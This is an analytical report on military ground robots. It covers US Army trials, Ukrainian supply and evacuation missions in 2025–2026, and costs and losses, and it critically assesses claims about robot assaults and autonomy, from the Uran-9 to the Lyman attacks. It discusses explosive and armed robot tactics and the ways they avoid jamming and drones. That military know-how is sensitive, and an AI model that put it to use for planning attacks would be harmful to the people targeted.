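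The first S-MET succeeded partly because the Army did not require it to drive itself. Molinelli (2024) explains in *The US Army picks Rheinmetall and HDT for the S-MET Increment II* that the Army wanted to get an existing radio-controlled vehicle into service quickly. The Army then paid two companies a combined $22 million for eight prototypes each of an improved version, and planned to choose one design in 2027 and buy about 2,195 vehicles. An order of that size would put ground robots in many more ordinary units than any of the self-driving trials have reached.

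Robots have driven themselves successfully on some simple deliveries. In early 2020 an Army robot in Europe picked up a load and drove three kilometres to a command post without anyone touching the controls, according to Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who oversaw the Fort Carson experiment. The task was much like a supply run, but with no enemy present. Coffman described only one trip and gave no success rate, and the route was less than half the distance to the platoon in the earlier example.

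The Army has since tried adding commercial software to vehicles it already owns. In August 2025 it gave three companies about $15.5 million in total to make its light Infantry Support Vehicles drive themselves. Soldiers were due to evaluate the results in May 2026 (John, 2025, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*). By July the Army had changed the programme.

### When soldiers run the test

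In most of the trials so far, developers were close by and knew how to avoid their own system's weak points. The Army has tried to correct for this through its xTech competitions, in which companies bring robots for troops to use. In one of them, xTechOverwatch, active-duty soldiers designed and carried out the missions. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army picks Overland AI for autonomous ground vehicles* reports that Overland AI, a company that grew out of RACER research, won a $2 million contract to supply vehicles to the 1st Cavalry Division and afterwards said that the competition had "exposed brittle technology". As a winner, the company has an obvious interest in saying that its rivals' robots failed.

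Lieutenant Colonel Chaney, who had no competitor's stake in the matter, reached a similar conclusion in March 2026. Drawing on Army experiments and the xTech competition, he found that autonomy which works in demonstrations often degrades in rough terrain and when people who don't know the system use it. His paper is a draft for comment, so the finding may change, but it is consistent with Dean's complaint about interventions and the trouble in Saudi Arabia. It is also a reason for caution about OFFSET's results, because the commanders in those trials were so practised.

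A robot can perform worse with inexperienced users even if its software is unchanged. An engineer who has watched a vehicle get stuck in tall grass 20 times will send it around the next patch. A soldier who has just received the vehicle will send it straight through, and may not know whether a pause means the software is planning or has failed. The 30 minutes of training at Fort Carson taught soldiers how to operate the controls. Learning when to distrust the robot probably takes much longer, and a unit that loses its trained operators has to start again.

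The Army has begun taking the robots to soldiers who might need them. Its 2nd Cavalry Regiment hosted another xTech contest at Vilseck, Germany, in March 2026. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army awards XTech win to ABRIS DG unmanned support vehicle* names a transport robot called UNEX as one of five winners. Defence Blog's *U.S. Army tests robotic casualty evacuation in Lithuania exercise* reports that soldiers from the same regiment practised evacuating casualties with ground robots at Pabradė, Lithuania, in May. This was part of a month of linked drills in which the Army also tested defences against drones. Combining evacuation with drone defence makes sense because a robot carrying a wounded soldier is slow and easy to see from the air. However, the casualties in an exercise are not really wounded, so a robot that stops does not endanger them as it could in combat.

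## Wartime records of resupply, evacuation and reconnaissance

The wartime record is far larger than anything from the trials, but it is much less clear whether a person or software was driving. In November 2026, Ukraine's armed forces logged an average of more than 1,000 supply and evacuation missions a day by ground robots, while Russia used drones to hunt the vehicles. DARPA's experiment in Texas, by comparison, had a little over 30 runs.

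### How many missions, and who counts them

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) announced in August 2026 that ground robots had passed 100,000 missions, a total that Bidochko dates to 20 August. By the end of November, the count for the year had reached 203,019, according to Ukrinform's *Наземні роботизовані комплекси цього року вже виконали понад 200 тисяч завдань* (2026) ("Ground robots have already carried out over 200,000 tasks this year").

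| Month, 2026 | Missions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 242 |
| March | 9,072 | 293 |
| May | 14,059 | 454 |
| July | 19,935 | 643 |
| August | 25,136 | 811 |
| September | 28,491 | 950 |
| October | 31,395 | 1,013 |
| November | 31,769 | 1,059 |

Growth slowed sharply in November, when the total rose by 1.2%. One month of data isn't enough to tell whether the army's supply of robots, a shortage of operators or the weather caused the slowdown.

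A mission in these figures is a supply delivery or an evacuation that a unit has logged in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' digital battlefield management system. Specialists at Brave1 then check the entries, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026). The total leaves out a lot of activity by robots that fight, scout or lay mines. The National Guard's units alone set 143,000 mines and other obstacles, according to the news aggregator h.ua's *Наземні роботи виконали понад 200 тисяч фронтових місій* (2026) ("Ground robots have carried out over 200,000 front-line missions").

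The ministry revises its figures slightly. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* gives June's total as 16,664, but an earlier headline from the same outlet had 16,676, and the December figure is 16,663. Such small revisions mean that either units log their missions accurately or the checks remove very few of them.

Censor.NET's *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026) explains that units earn "e-points" for robot missions and can exchange them for drones, robots, jamming equipment and parts. This also gives units a reason to log every mission, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Most of it seems to come from more units using robots. The same report says the number of units using them rose from 117 to 230 while monthly missions rose from about 7,500 to 14,000, so each unit averaged just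 over 60 missions a month at both the start and end of the period. The Insider puts the number of units at only 67 in November 2025.

In March 2026 Chaney, the American officer who found that autonomy often degrades outside demonstrations, described ground robots as still a niche. The description is defensible for that month, when The Insider counted 167 Ukrainian units using robots, each averaging fewer than two missions a day. It is much harder to defend for November, at least for Ukrainian supply work, though it is still fair for software that drives the robot.

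The ministry says robots replaced soldiers more than 200,000 times, but some of the loads they carried would otherwise have gone by air or not at all. Bidochko notes that heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

### What the robots carry

Bidochko reports that about 95% of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, are logistics or evacuation, and 2% are combat. The brigade's monthly deliveries by robot rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. A soldier carries about 20 kilograms, according to Media Center Ukraine's *3rd Assault Brigade revolutionizes logistics* (2025), so 300 tons equals about 15,000 soldiers' loads.

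At 200 kilograms per trip, the same tonnage would take 1,500 trips, or a fifth of all the missions Ukraine logged in January 2026. One brigade may have made that many trips, its robots may have carried heavier loads, or it may not have logged every trip.

Shorokh, who commands the brigade's robot battalion, told Kyiv Post that his machines take ten tons to forward positions in a typical week and move up to 370 tons across the brigade in a month. Ten tons a week is only about 43 tons a month, so shorter or safer routes probably account for much of the 370 tons.

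The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment makes up to 90% of its deliveries by robot, according to Bidochko, and the Modern War Institute at West Point gives 90% for the cities of Pokrovsk and Myrnohrad. An air assault brigade described by Odessa Journal moves about 80% of its front-line supplies by robot, but that is only 10 to 12 tons a month. The units must be counting very different things as front-line supplies, so averaging these percentages would not give a reliable national figure.

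The share of supply work also varies across the army. In 2025, a Ukrainian ground forces officer said that 47% of robot missions were deliveries or evacuations, while the rest included engineering work and missions with explosive one-way robots (Small Wars Journal, 2025). Demand for carriers has since grown so much that the Khartiia Corps has been converting assault robots into supply vehicles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Khartiia Corps converts assault robots into frontline supply carriers*.

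### A supply run from start to finish

Most runs happen at night. Small Wars Journal reports that units avoid daylight because the vehicles are easy to spot and vulnerable to FPV drones, small aircraft that pilots steer into the target using an onboard camera. According to Odessa Journal, the area where drones make movement this dangerous is about 5 kilometres deep, and more than 20 kilometres deep in the worst sectors.

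People plan the route, and soldiers then load the vehicle by hand. Crews also practise route planning. In the evacuation event at a Ukrainian robot competition, teams had to do everything from choosing the route to delivering a dummy casualty, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives*.

A person normally drives these robots. Frontliner's *Robotic warfare* follows a robot called Tarhan as it carries nearly 200 kilograms of food and ammunition to the front, while its operator steers it from dozens of kilometres away using its camera feed.

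That camera sits low, so it shows nearby ruts clearly but gives a poor view of the next junction. A small drone overhead can show the crew which track leads to the dugout or whether a wreck blocks the road beyond the bend. It also helps them find the robot's position when satellite navigation fails, as on the 92nd Brigade's run. The drone provides sensing that a laboratory vehicle would get from a lidar and an onboard map, but a person has to interpret the picture. The crew also has to keep the drone in the air and rely on another link that can fail.

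The robot's own link usually passes through several relays. In a mesh network, each radio passes on signals from the others, so a command can travel around a hill or past a broken relay. Asia Times reports that the 92nd Brigade combines several such networks with fibre-optic lines and Wi-Fi bridges, which are radio links between two fixed points.

Switching between links helps only while at least one still works, and heavy jamming can cut them all. A robot without software to continue on its own then has to wait until the crew restores contact, perhaps by moving a relay.

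Sending a robot reduces the time people spend in the open but does not eliminate it. Soldiers have to leave cover to unload it at the destination, and they sometimes have to recover it as well. A photograph from 12 November 2026 in UNITED24 Media shows soldiers helping a vehicle that had driven onto sand beside a road in the Donetsk region.

### What the software does in late 2026

The best-documented exception to remote driving is the Lava regiment's supply run in the Kharkiv region in October 2026. According to 24 Kanal's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026) ("Ukrainian ground robot with AI carries out a mission in combat conditions for the first time"), software drove 93% of the 20-kilometre route and an operator steered the remaining 1.4 kilometres. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) rounds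 the software's share to 19 kilometres. Mukhina may have been describing the same run when she wrote of a robot covering almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, since the distance and method match.

Another robot had first scanned the route with lidar to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot followed that model, used its cameras to recognise the road, the verge and obstacles, and drove around the obstacles. The operator could correct the route and set the speed for particular stretches.

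| Decision | Ordinary remote-controlled run | Lava's run |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | People | People |
| The route | Crew | Scanned beforehand; operator could correct it |
| The next few metres | Operator | Software, for 93% of the distance |
| Response to an obstacle | Operator | Software, except at dense vegetation |
| Response to an enemy | Operator and drone crew | Crew watching for drones, mines and ambushes |
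| Turning back | Operator or commander | Not published |

This is a much stronger result than a demonstration on a test range, but the 93% does not show that a robot had to cross the same dangerous ground beforehand, or that the model becomes less reliable with every new crater.

InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) ("Over 90% of a combat route on AI") reports that Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's robot battalion, said the software can manage on average only 20% to 30% of typical routes because of difficult terrain and obstacles. He may have meant 20% to 30% of each route's length or of all routes. Either way, the October route was unusually suitable. Kopach has less reason than a manufacturer to understate or overstate what the technology can do, so his figure is probably the best available guide to the abilities of fielded software.

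In the other well-known case, Tencore's AI Kit drove robots on a 17-hour front-line route for the Achilles brigade, according to the company's account in Katola. Such runs are a tiny share of all missions. Even 100 software-driven missions in October would have been only about one in 300 that month.

Two simpler functions could help more crews. "Return on lost link" sends a robot back the way it came when the signal fails. Convoy following makes a robot copy the path of the vehicle in front, so one driver can bring several loads. Both should be easier than crossing unmapped ground, because the robot repeats a path that a vehicle has just driven. But a robot needs to know its position to retrace its route, and jamming can make its position difficult to determine.

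There is little public evidence that Ukrainian crews routinely use either function. In late November, the Lava regiment said that having one operator run a group of robots was still a plan. Automatic switching between radio links is better established and useful, but it does not decide where a robot goes.

Ukraine's stated aim is to automate most processes while a human operator always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate, according to the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine's 'Future Force' Interview Series*. "Move" probably means that a person orders the journey, since a literal reading would rule out what the Lava robot did at every obstacle.

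### The Bizon run near Pokrovsk

In March 2026, Ukrainian commanders near Pokrovsk sent a ground robot called Bizon to evacuate a casualty because they judged the route too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle. Bidochko, citing a white paper on a NATO website, writes that the robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way and took 12 hours. An FPV drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

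The average speed was about 2 kilometres per hour, slower than a walk. The account doesn't include a breakdown of the time spent driving, waiting and loading, or a description of what the robot did while it was out of contact. It does show that people made the most important decision. They chose the robot after comparing the risk to a crew with the risk to a casualty travelling alone.

### Thirty-three days and seven robots

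The other case began with a soldier who was severely wounded in a settlement that Russian forces controlled. *Robot rescue*, in the British Army's magazine *Soldier*, reports that he had a shattered foot and that aerial drones brought him food and water. Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion, which ran the rescue, said that six attempts to reach him had failed. *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued*, from Euromaidan Press, reports that each attempt used a ground robot and that all six robots were destroyed or stopped working. Four of them belonged to neighbouring units.

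The seventh robot was a MAUL, a remote-controlled vehicle with an armoured capsule on top and airless metal wheels. It can carry up to 200 kilograms and travel 100 kilometres off-road, according to Sandboxx's *Drone rescues Ukrainian soldier stranded for 33 days behind enemy lines*. About halfway to the soldier, it ran over an anti-personnel mine, which blew off a wheel. The operators could still control it, so they kept going.

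A robot carried a wounded Ukrainian soldier out of enemy-controlled territory in a capsule, through a drone attack. The whole route was 64 kilometres, according to the battalion's statement in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. It took 5 hours and 58 minutes, according to Polskie Radio (2025), at an average of almost 11 kilometres per hour. The battalion announced the rescue on 3 November 2025, and most reports describe it as coming 33 days after the injury.

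Soldier places the man around 30 kilometres behind Russian lines. That is nearly half the length of the round trip, so the robot would have had to start almost at the front line. The man was probably closer to the front line, with a good part of the journey on the Ukrainian side.

Ukraine's presidential office confirmed the six failures and the success when Volodymyr Zelenskyy decorated the battalion's soldiers. Nothing in these accounts suggests that software chose the route or drove the robot. The robot was useful because it could keep moving with a wheel missing and because commanders were willing to lose one six times. Bidochko argues that the exchange was justified because the alternative was to send rescue teams repeatedly across the same ground.

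### Travelling without a medic

Severe bleeding can kill in minutes, and a casualty travelling alone in the capsule has nobody to tighten a slipped tourniquet, clear a blocked airway, give pain relief or notice that breathing has stopped. In the 33-day case, a medic began to stabilise the soldier only after the capsule returned, as a photograph published by UNITED24 Media shows. If the outward and return journeys took equally long, the soldier was alone for about three hours, and the Bizon's passenger may have been alone for around six.

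A robot therefore suits a casualty who is fairly stable, and the soldier who had already lived for a month with his wound was an extreme example. The casualty also has to climb aboard or have someone there to lift him. A small robot carries only one or two people per trip, but a medic told Small Wars Journal that nine times out of ten she faced a mass-casualty situation.

The fair comparison, though, is often with no vehicle at all. Bidochko mentions cases in which soldiers had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. The 3rd Assault Brigade reports that robots now carry out all its evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers from the battlefield. An armoured capsule can also do what a stretcher cannot. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ground robot helps evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldier on 11th attempt* (2026) recounts an earlier mission in which a Russian drone struck a robot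 with a casualty aboard. A neighbouring unit fetched him, and he had no new injuries. (Whether the law protects such a vehicle as it does an ambulance is a separate question.)

### Failed attempts and selective reporting

The rescue in Ukrainska Pravda's headline took 11 attempts. Militarnyi's *After 275 Days on Position, Soldier Evacuated from Vovchansk by Ground Drone* reports that in December 2025 the 57th Brigade needed four attempts to evacuate a nearly immobile soldier from a position in Vovchansk, about ten metres from Russian troops. Including the 33-day case, the three successful rescues took 22 attempts in total, though some of those attempts may not have involved a robot.

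This is not a typical success rate, and neither are the mission totals. Reporters cover such rescues because they are difficult, and units describe them after an attempt succeeds, so each reported series ends in success. If a soldier dies after the fifth failed attempt, the unit may not announce it. Easier evacuations get little or no coverage. For example, Asia Times gives one sentence to the 92nd Brigade company's rescue of two casualties, including a wounded man it had decided not to fetch the night before.

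Publicity also brings money. Kyiv Post reports that about half of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robots were gifts. Donors presumably prefer to see robots succeed. The medical battalion deserves some credit for disclosing its six losses. The disclosure made the success look more heroic, but it also gave readers a usable figure.

### Why aerial drones do most of the scouting

Every Ukrainian brigade has companies or battalions of aerial drones for reconnaissance and strikes, according to the Ukrainian Ground Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems*. Ground robots also do reconnaissance, but the monthly mission figures don't include it and published accounts seldom describe it.

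The main reason is that a camera one metre off the ground can't see over a two-metre hedge, while a drone 100 metres up and 500 metres away can see everything behind the hedge except a strip about 10 metres deep. The drone also doesn't have to cross mines, mud and craters, and it can move to another viewpoint in seconds. Trees with thick leaves are one of the few obstacles that block a drone's view more than a ground robot's.

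Ground robots are better suited than small drones to watching one place for a long time. A ground robot can park with its motor off and watch a junction for hours, while a small drone has to keep using power to stay in the air. The ground robot can also carry heavier sensors. The one that scanned the Lava regiment's route measured the ground in more detail than a view from above would easily provide. When the task is to find the enemy, the aircraft usually scouts for the ground robot, which is the reverse of the arrangement in many brochures.

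### Losses, prices and lifespans

Robots on active sectors usually last only three or four missions, according to InternetUA's report of the interview with Kopach. If the risk is the same each time, 25% to 33% of missions end with the robot lost. But a Ukrainian soldier told the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that his unit used one TERMIT for 18 sorties in a month, and that it was moving for 88.5 hours in total. At a 25% risk per mission, a robot would have less than a 1% chance of surviving 18 missions, so that TERMIT was almost certainly working in a quieter area.

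The national figures also suggest that most robots last longer than Kopach's. If each robot lasted four missions, 203,019 missions would have used up about 50,000 robots in 11 months. Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. Production has grown since, but it would have had to more than triple to replace that many.

Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for one robot, and Kyiv Post a base price of about $22,000 in the 3rd Assault Brigade. The cost of a delivery then depends mostly on how long the robot survives:

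cost per kilogram = price / (missions × load).

A $22,000 robot that carries 200 kilograms on each of four missions costs about $28 per kilogram delivered. Over 18 missions, the cost falls to about $6 per kilogram. Neither figure includes the crew, the overhead drone, the relays or repairs. Units save money by recovering damaged robots, although recovery can put people or another robot at risk. Litnarovych's *Ukrainian Soldiers Show Evacuation of Their “Wounded” Robot Comrade From the Frontline* describes footage of the 25th Airborne Brigade recovering one.

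At these costs, expensive autonomy is hard to justify unless it makes robots last longer. If a $22,000 robot lasts four missions, adding $5,000 of sensors and computing would require it to last about five to break even on cost per kilogram delivered. That improvement is plausible in a dangerous sector, since a robot that doesn't stop when jammed is harder to hit. Nobody has published a comparison of how long robots last with and without the added autonomy.

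Trained people are scarce as well. The 3rd Assault Brigade's school for robot operators has an eight-month waiting list and too few instructors, according to Drone Industry's *UGV is expensive hardware, but compared to human life, it costs pennies*. Software that lets one operator run two robots might therefore help Ukraine more than software that improves how a single robot drives.

### Russian ground robots

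Russia also uses ground robots for supply on a large scale, and the Lowy Institute reports a sharp rise in the winter of 2025. The available numbers come from Ukraine, which is attacking the robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) claimed more than 500 destroyed or knocked out in August 2026. Vivdych's *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (2026) reports that the claimed total for the year had passed 4,000 by late November.

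Vivdych points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's tally was lower, at 3,213 since 2022. The larger number may include damaged robots that Russia repaired, or the same robot hit twice. Even the lower tally implies a fleet of thousands.

Ukraine says these losses have forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back into supply runs. If so, that would be good evidence of how much the robots had been doing. But the two armies' loss rates cannot be compared, because there is no Russian count of missions and no matching Ukrainian count of losses.

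## Wartime reports of robot assaults

Combat makes up only 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks but produces most of the headlines. Reporters use words such as "stormed", "cleared" and "captured" loosely. A robot reaches a position if it arrives in working order, and destroys the position if it wrecks the shelter or weapon there. Clearing it means making sure nobody left in its trenches and dugouts can fight, and holding it means staying to keep the enemy from coming back. An attacker can reach and destroy a position in the morning and find the enemy in it again by evening.

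### The Uran-9 in Syria

Russia's Uran-9 is a 12-ton vehicle with a 30-millimetre gun and anti-tank missiles. UNITED24 Media's *From Hype to Humiliation* lists its advertised features, which include some ability to find, identify and engage an enemy "without manual human direction". The Russian army tested it in Syria, and in April 2018 Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg. He concluded that it could not perform its assigned tasks, according to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*.

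The worst problem was the radio link. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, reports that operators were supposed to control the Uran-9 from several kilometres away but managed only 300 to 500 metres among low-rise buildings. They lost control 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half. At its top off-road speed of 15 miles per hour, the vehicle would travel about 400 metres in a minute, which is most of its control range. The short range also puts operators dangerously close to the enemy, a problem the US Army later had with its Robotic Combat Vehicle.

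The weapons were unreliable too. A translation of the findings by btvtinfo (2019), a blog, lists six delays or failures of the gun, eight faults in the missile launch circuits and two failures of the thermal sight. The vehicle could fire only while stationary. An analyst at the British arms company BAE Systems, quoted in Overt Defense's *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (2019), also described "significant delays" after the operator gave the command to fire. The analyst thought ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years to be ready for such complex tasks.

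These findings are unusually believable because a Russian official was describing a Russian weapon's failure. There is some doubt about how much fighting the Uran-9 did, because the Russian findings refer to combat missions, while according to UNITED24 Media's headline it broke down "before seeing combat". Neither account describes it entering a defended position, and none of the published findings describes its software choosing a target.

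### Khartiia's attack near Lyptsi

On 20 December 2024, Sergeant Volodymyr Dehtiarov told Ukrainian television that his unit, the Khartiia Brigade of the National Guard, had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* quotes him as saying the brigade used "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment". These included explosive FPV drones and ground robots with machine guns, with surveillance drones in support.

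Dehtiarov was the brigade's spokesman, and most of what is known comes from the brigade. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that maps the war from public evidence, notes in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) that he did not specify the date of the attack or which positions the machines had destroyed. A newsletter article republished by the Kyiv Independent (2025) places the attack at sunrise in December but does not give the day. The reported "dozens" of machines included both aircraft and ground robots, so the number of ground robots could have been anywhere from a handful to a few dozen.

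According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, the brigade wanted to destroy fortifications, force the Russians to regroup, prepare the way for later attacks and find out how well the machines stood up to combat. The attack could achieve these aims even if nobody occupied the ground afterwards. FPV drones have pilots by definition, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the machine guns fired without an operator.

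UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First Ever Assault Done Exclusively With Drones* says that no product could yet replace human soldiers, and lists reliability and coordination among the problems. Coordination is hard because each operator sees the battle through one camera, and a robot that stalls on a narrow track can block the ones behind it.

### The surrender of July 2025

The best case for a robot "capturing" a position comes from the Kharkiv region in July 2025. The 3rd Assault Brigade says it used FPV drones and explosive ground robots to attack a fortified Russian position that other units had failed to take. It says one robot blew up at a dugout, and when a second approached, the surviving Russians signalled that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to the Ukrainian lines, and the brigade took over the position.

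The brigade published video of the surrender, which is stronger evidence than a spokesman's statement. But the brigade chose which footage to release, and the video can't show how much earlier fighting had weakened the defenders or how close the nearest Ukrainian infantry were.

The most important decision in this action was not to detonate the second robot. An operator had to notice the signal, believe it and hold back, all within the time it took the robot to arrive. (The law on surrendering to a machine is a separate matter.)

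The position fell because its defenders gave up. If they had stayed underground and kept quiet, the crew could not easily have told whether anyone inside was still alive.

### Small attacks, November 2025 to July 2026

In November 2025, the Ukrainian Third Army Corps used a small explosive robot against three Russian soldiers near Novoselivka, in the Lyman area. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* describes drone footage of the attack and says the robot was remote-controlled. It approached through grass and branches, and one soldier heard it too late to get away. The explosion killed one man and wounded another, and an FPV drone killed the third as he ran for cover. Euromaidan Press called this the first combat use of explosive ground robots, although the 3rd Assault Brigade had announced using them four months earlier.

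Matusiak (2026), in *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"), describes two more small operations. In May 2026, the 100th Mechanised Brigade attacked with three robots. One distracted the defenders while another carried 300 kilograms of explosives to their shelter. Matusiak calls the attack successful but does not say whether Ukrainian soldiers then occupied the position. In July, the 33rd Assault Brigade tried out the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, in an operation closer to a weapon trial than to the capture of a position.

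Ukrainian forces also landed a ground robot on the Kinburn Spit, a strip of sand between the Dnipro estuary and the Black Sea. Soldiers landing there would have to arrive by boat with little cover, so it makes sense to send a machine first. Putting a robot ashore is only the first of the four achievements.

The May attack is the most instructive of these because it required a plan that gave the robots different roles. Nothing in Matusiak's account suggests that software came up with the idea of using a decoy, and armies have long used similar tactics with soldiers.

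### Operation Vivaldi

Vivaldi was a Ukrainian counteroffensive north of Lyman, in the Donetsk region, led by the Third Army Corps. It was far larger than any earlier action and is the main source of claims that robots can help retake territory.

Reports disagree about the operation's dates. Matusiak places it in September and October 2026, but the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) refers to a counteroffensive already under way near Lyman. The operation had several phases, and the corps may have begun using its name publicly only after the fighting started.

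The figures for recovered territory also differ, mostly in ways that timing could explain. Radio Svoboda's *Украинский Третий армейский корпус сообщил о новых успехах под Лиманом* ("Ukrainian Third Army Corps reports new successes near Lyman") gives over 100 square kilometres. On 26 September, the corps commander, Andrii Biletskyi, claimed more than 125, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина впервые применила боевых роботов против российской армии в Донбассе* (2026) ("Ukraine uses combat robots against the Russian army in Donbas for the first time"). Some English-language reports give 48 square miles, or about 124 square kilometres, which is probably the same claim. Matusiak's figure of more than 176 square kilometres also covers October.

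Some independent evidence suggests that Ukrainian forces did advance. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 9, 2026* (2026) reports that Russian military bloggers were already writing in early September that their forces had withdrawn from forward positions. ISW thought its maps underestimated the Ukrainian gains, but it could not establish their extent from the public evidence.

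The casualty figures have no such support. Biletskyi claimed that the second phase alone killed more than 800 Russian soldiers and that total Russian losses exceeded 3,000. That total is not absurd for one sector, given that Ukraine's General Staff claimed 42,020 Russian casualties along the whole front in August. But it comes from the unit that did the fighting, and The Moscow Times does not report how many of those losses ground robots caused.

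The robots' part in the advance is hardest to judge. Biletskyi said that drones and ground robots always went ahead of the infantry in assaults, so infantry still followed. Mukhina (2026) reports in *New Vivaldi tactic* that robots with grenade launchers cleared Russian positions and then blew themselves up inside the shelters. A robot that explodes in a shelter destroys it but can't check the rest of the position for survivors, so "cleared" is too strong unless another robot, a drone or a soldier checked afterwards.

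ISW gives ground robots a smaller role in explaining the advance. Zoria (2026), in *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*, reports that armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which ISW took as a sign that Ukraine had the advantage in drones. Sleiman (2026), in ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 26, 2026*, cites a Ukrainian battalion commander who said the first phase concentrated on Russian reinforcements. Ukrainian forces struck the motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles trying to reach groups of Russians who had slipped behind the lines.

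If Russian drones couldn't stop armoured vehicles, they probably couldn't stop many ground robots either. The robots may have done well in Vivaldi largely because other forces had already removed the drones, which were the greatest threat to them. Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the corps's strike-robot unit, said machines had replaced about 6,000 infantrymen, but he was referring largely to supply and evacuation.

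### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

On 6 November 2026, several outlets reported an attack by 28 armed ground robots on Russian positions near Lyman. Matusiak says it took place by the Chornyi Zherebets river, against units of Russia's 144th Motor Rifle Division. No Ukrainian infantry took part. Eighteen of the robots each carried two anti-tank grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the trenches.

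Nearly all of this comes from the Russian side. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* attributes the total, the weapons and the outcome to Russian Telegram channels, and adds the condition "if the reported figures are accurate". Matusiak states the same numbers as fact. The two articles therefore do not independently confirm each other.

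There is also visual evidence of the attack. According to Matusiak, the Israeli military commentator Igal Levin first drew attention to it after going through alarmed posts on Russian channels, which called the battle the largest with ground robots ever filmed. Such images are good evidence that a large group of robots attacked, but weaker evidence that there were exactly 28, since a camera may film the same robot twice or miss one in the trees.

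Russian sources say their forces stopped the attack with large numbers of FPV drones and explosives dropped from the air. Writers sympathetic to Ukraine accept this account, even though an army has an obvious reason to claim victory. Matusiak advises a sober view of the results, and Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, writes that the Russian drones "won this time". Nobody has published how many robots reached a trench, or whether they killed anyone or destroyed anything before the drones stopped them.

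"Zero soldiers" means that no soldiers crossed the open ground. If each robot had a driver and a navigator, like the 92nd Brigade's supply robot, the attack would have needed 56 operators, not counting drone pilots, compared with about 30 soldiers in an infantry platoon. It may have needed fewer if the crews were smaller or some robots waited while others moved, but such an attack probably does more to keep soldiers out of danger than to reduce the number needed.

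### How "autonomous" enters the story

The word appears mostly in accounts of a tactic that the Third Army Corps calls "Gryphon" and first announced during Vivaldi. Heavy drones set down small explosive robots more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian front. Radio Svoboda's *Провал РФ біля Лиману* ("Russia's failure near Lyman") quotes the claim that Ukraine was the first country to land ground robots this way.

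Accounts describe what happens next in different terms. Matusiak writes that the robots begin an "autonomous advance" to their assigned targets. The Moscow Times says that, judging by the video, they moved through Russian positions, looked for targets and attacked them "independently". Udinmwen's *Ukraine just found a new way to put attack robots behind Russian lines* (2026), in TechRadar, has "no humans involved!" in its headline, but the description of its picture calls the robot shown "remote-controlled". That robot is a Droid TW 12.7, which may not be the model that the drones dropped, so the description doesn't establish whether the dropped robots were remote-controlled.

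Video also can't settle whether a robot steered itself, because one steered by radio looks the same from above. If any of the footage came from the camera of a robot that then blew up, it would suggest remote control. The robot must have had a working link to send the pictures before the explosion, and an operator could have used them to steer.

Matusiak also credits remote control for the lack of Ukrainian casualties in the 28-robot attack, and writes that larger attacks will need fibre-optic control or elements of AI to get past jamming. A force whose robots could already find and attack targets alone would have less need of either. A simpler reading of "autonomous advance" is that the robots drive the last stretch on their own wheels after the drone releases them.

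Defense Express is similarly ambiguous when it contrasts the "remotely operated weapon carriers" in the November attack with the robots that carry explosives. The contrast is more likely between robots that shoot and robots that blow up than between remote-controlled robots and ones that drive themselves. The explosive robot at Novoselivka was remote-controlled.

AI-assisted aiming, which is separate from driving, finds a person or vehicle in the camera picture and keeps the gun pointed at it while the robot or the target moves. The Droid's developers advertise this kind of software. It takes over part of a gunner's skill and would have helped the Uran-9, which had trouble hitting targets that appeared only briefly, but the operator still decides whether to fire. Ukraine's stated aim is for a person always to make the final decision to fire or detonate. This policy does not prove what happened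 in each attack, but apart from the Moscow Times' reading of the Gryphon video, none of these accounts describes software choosing whom to attack.

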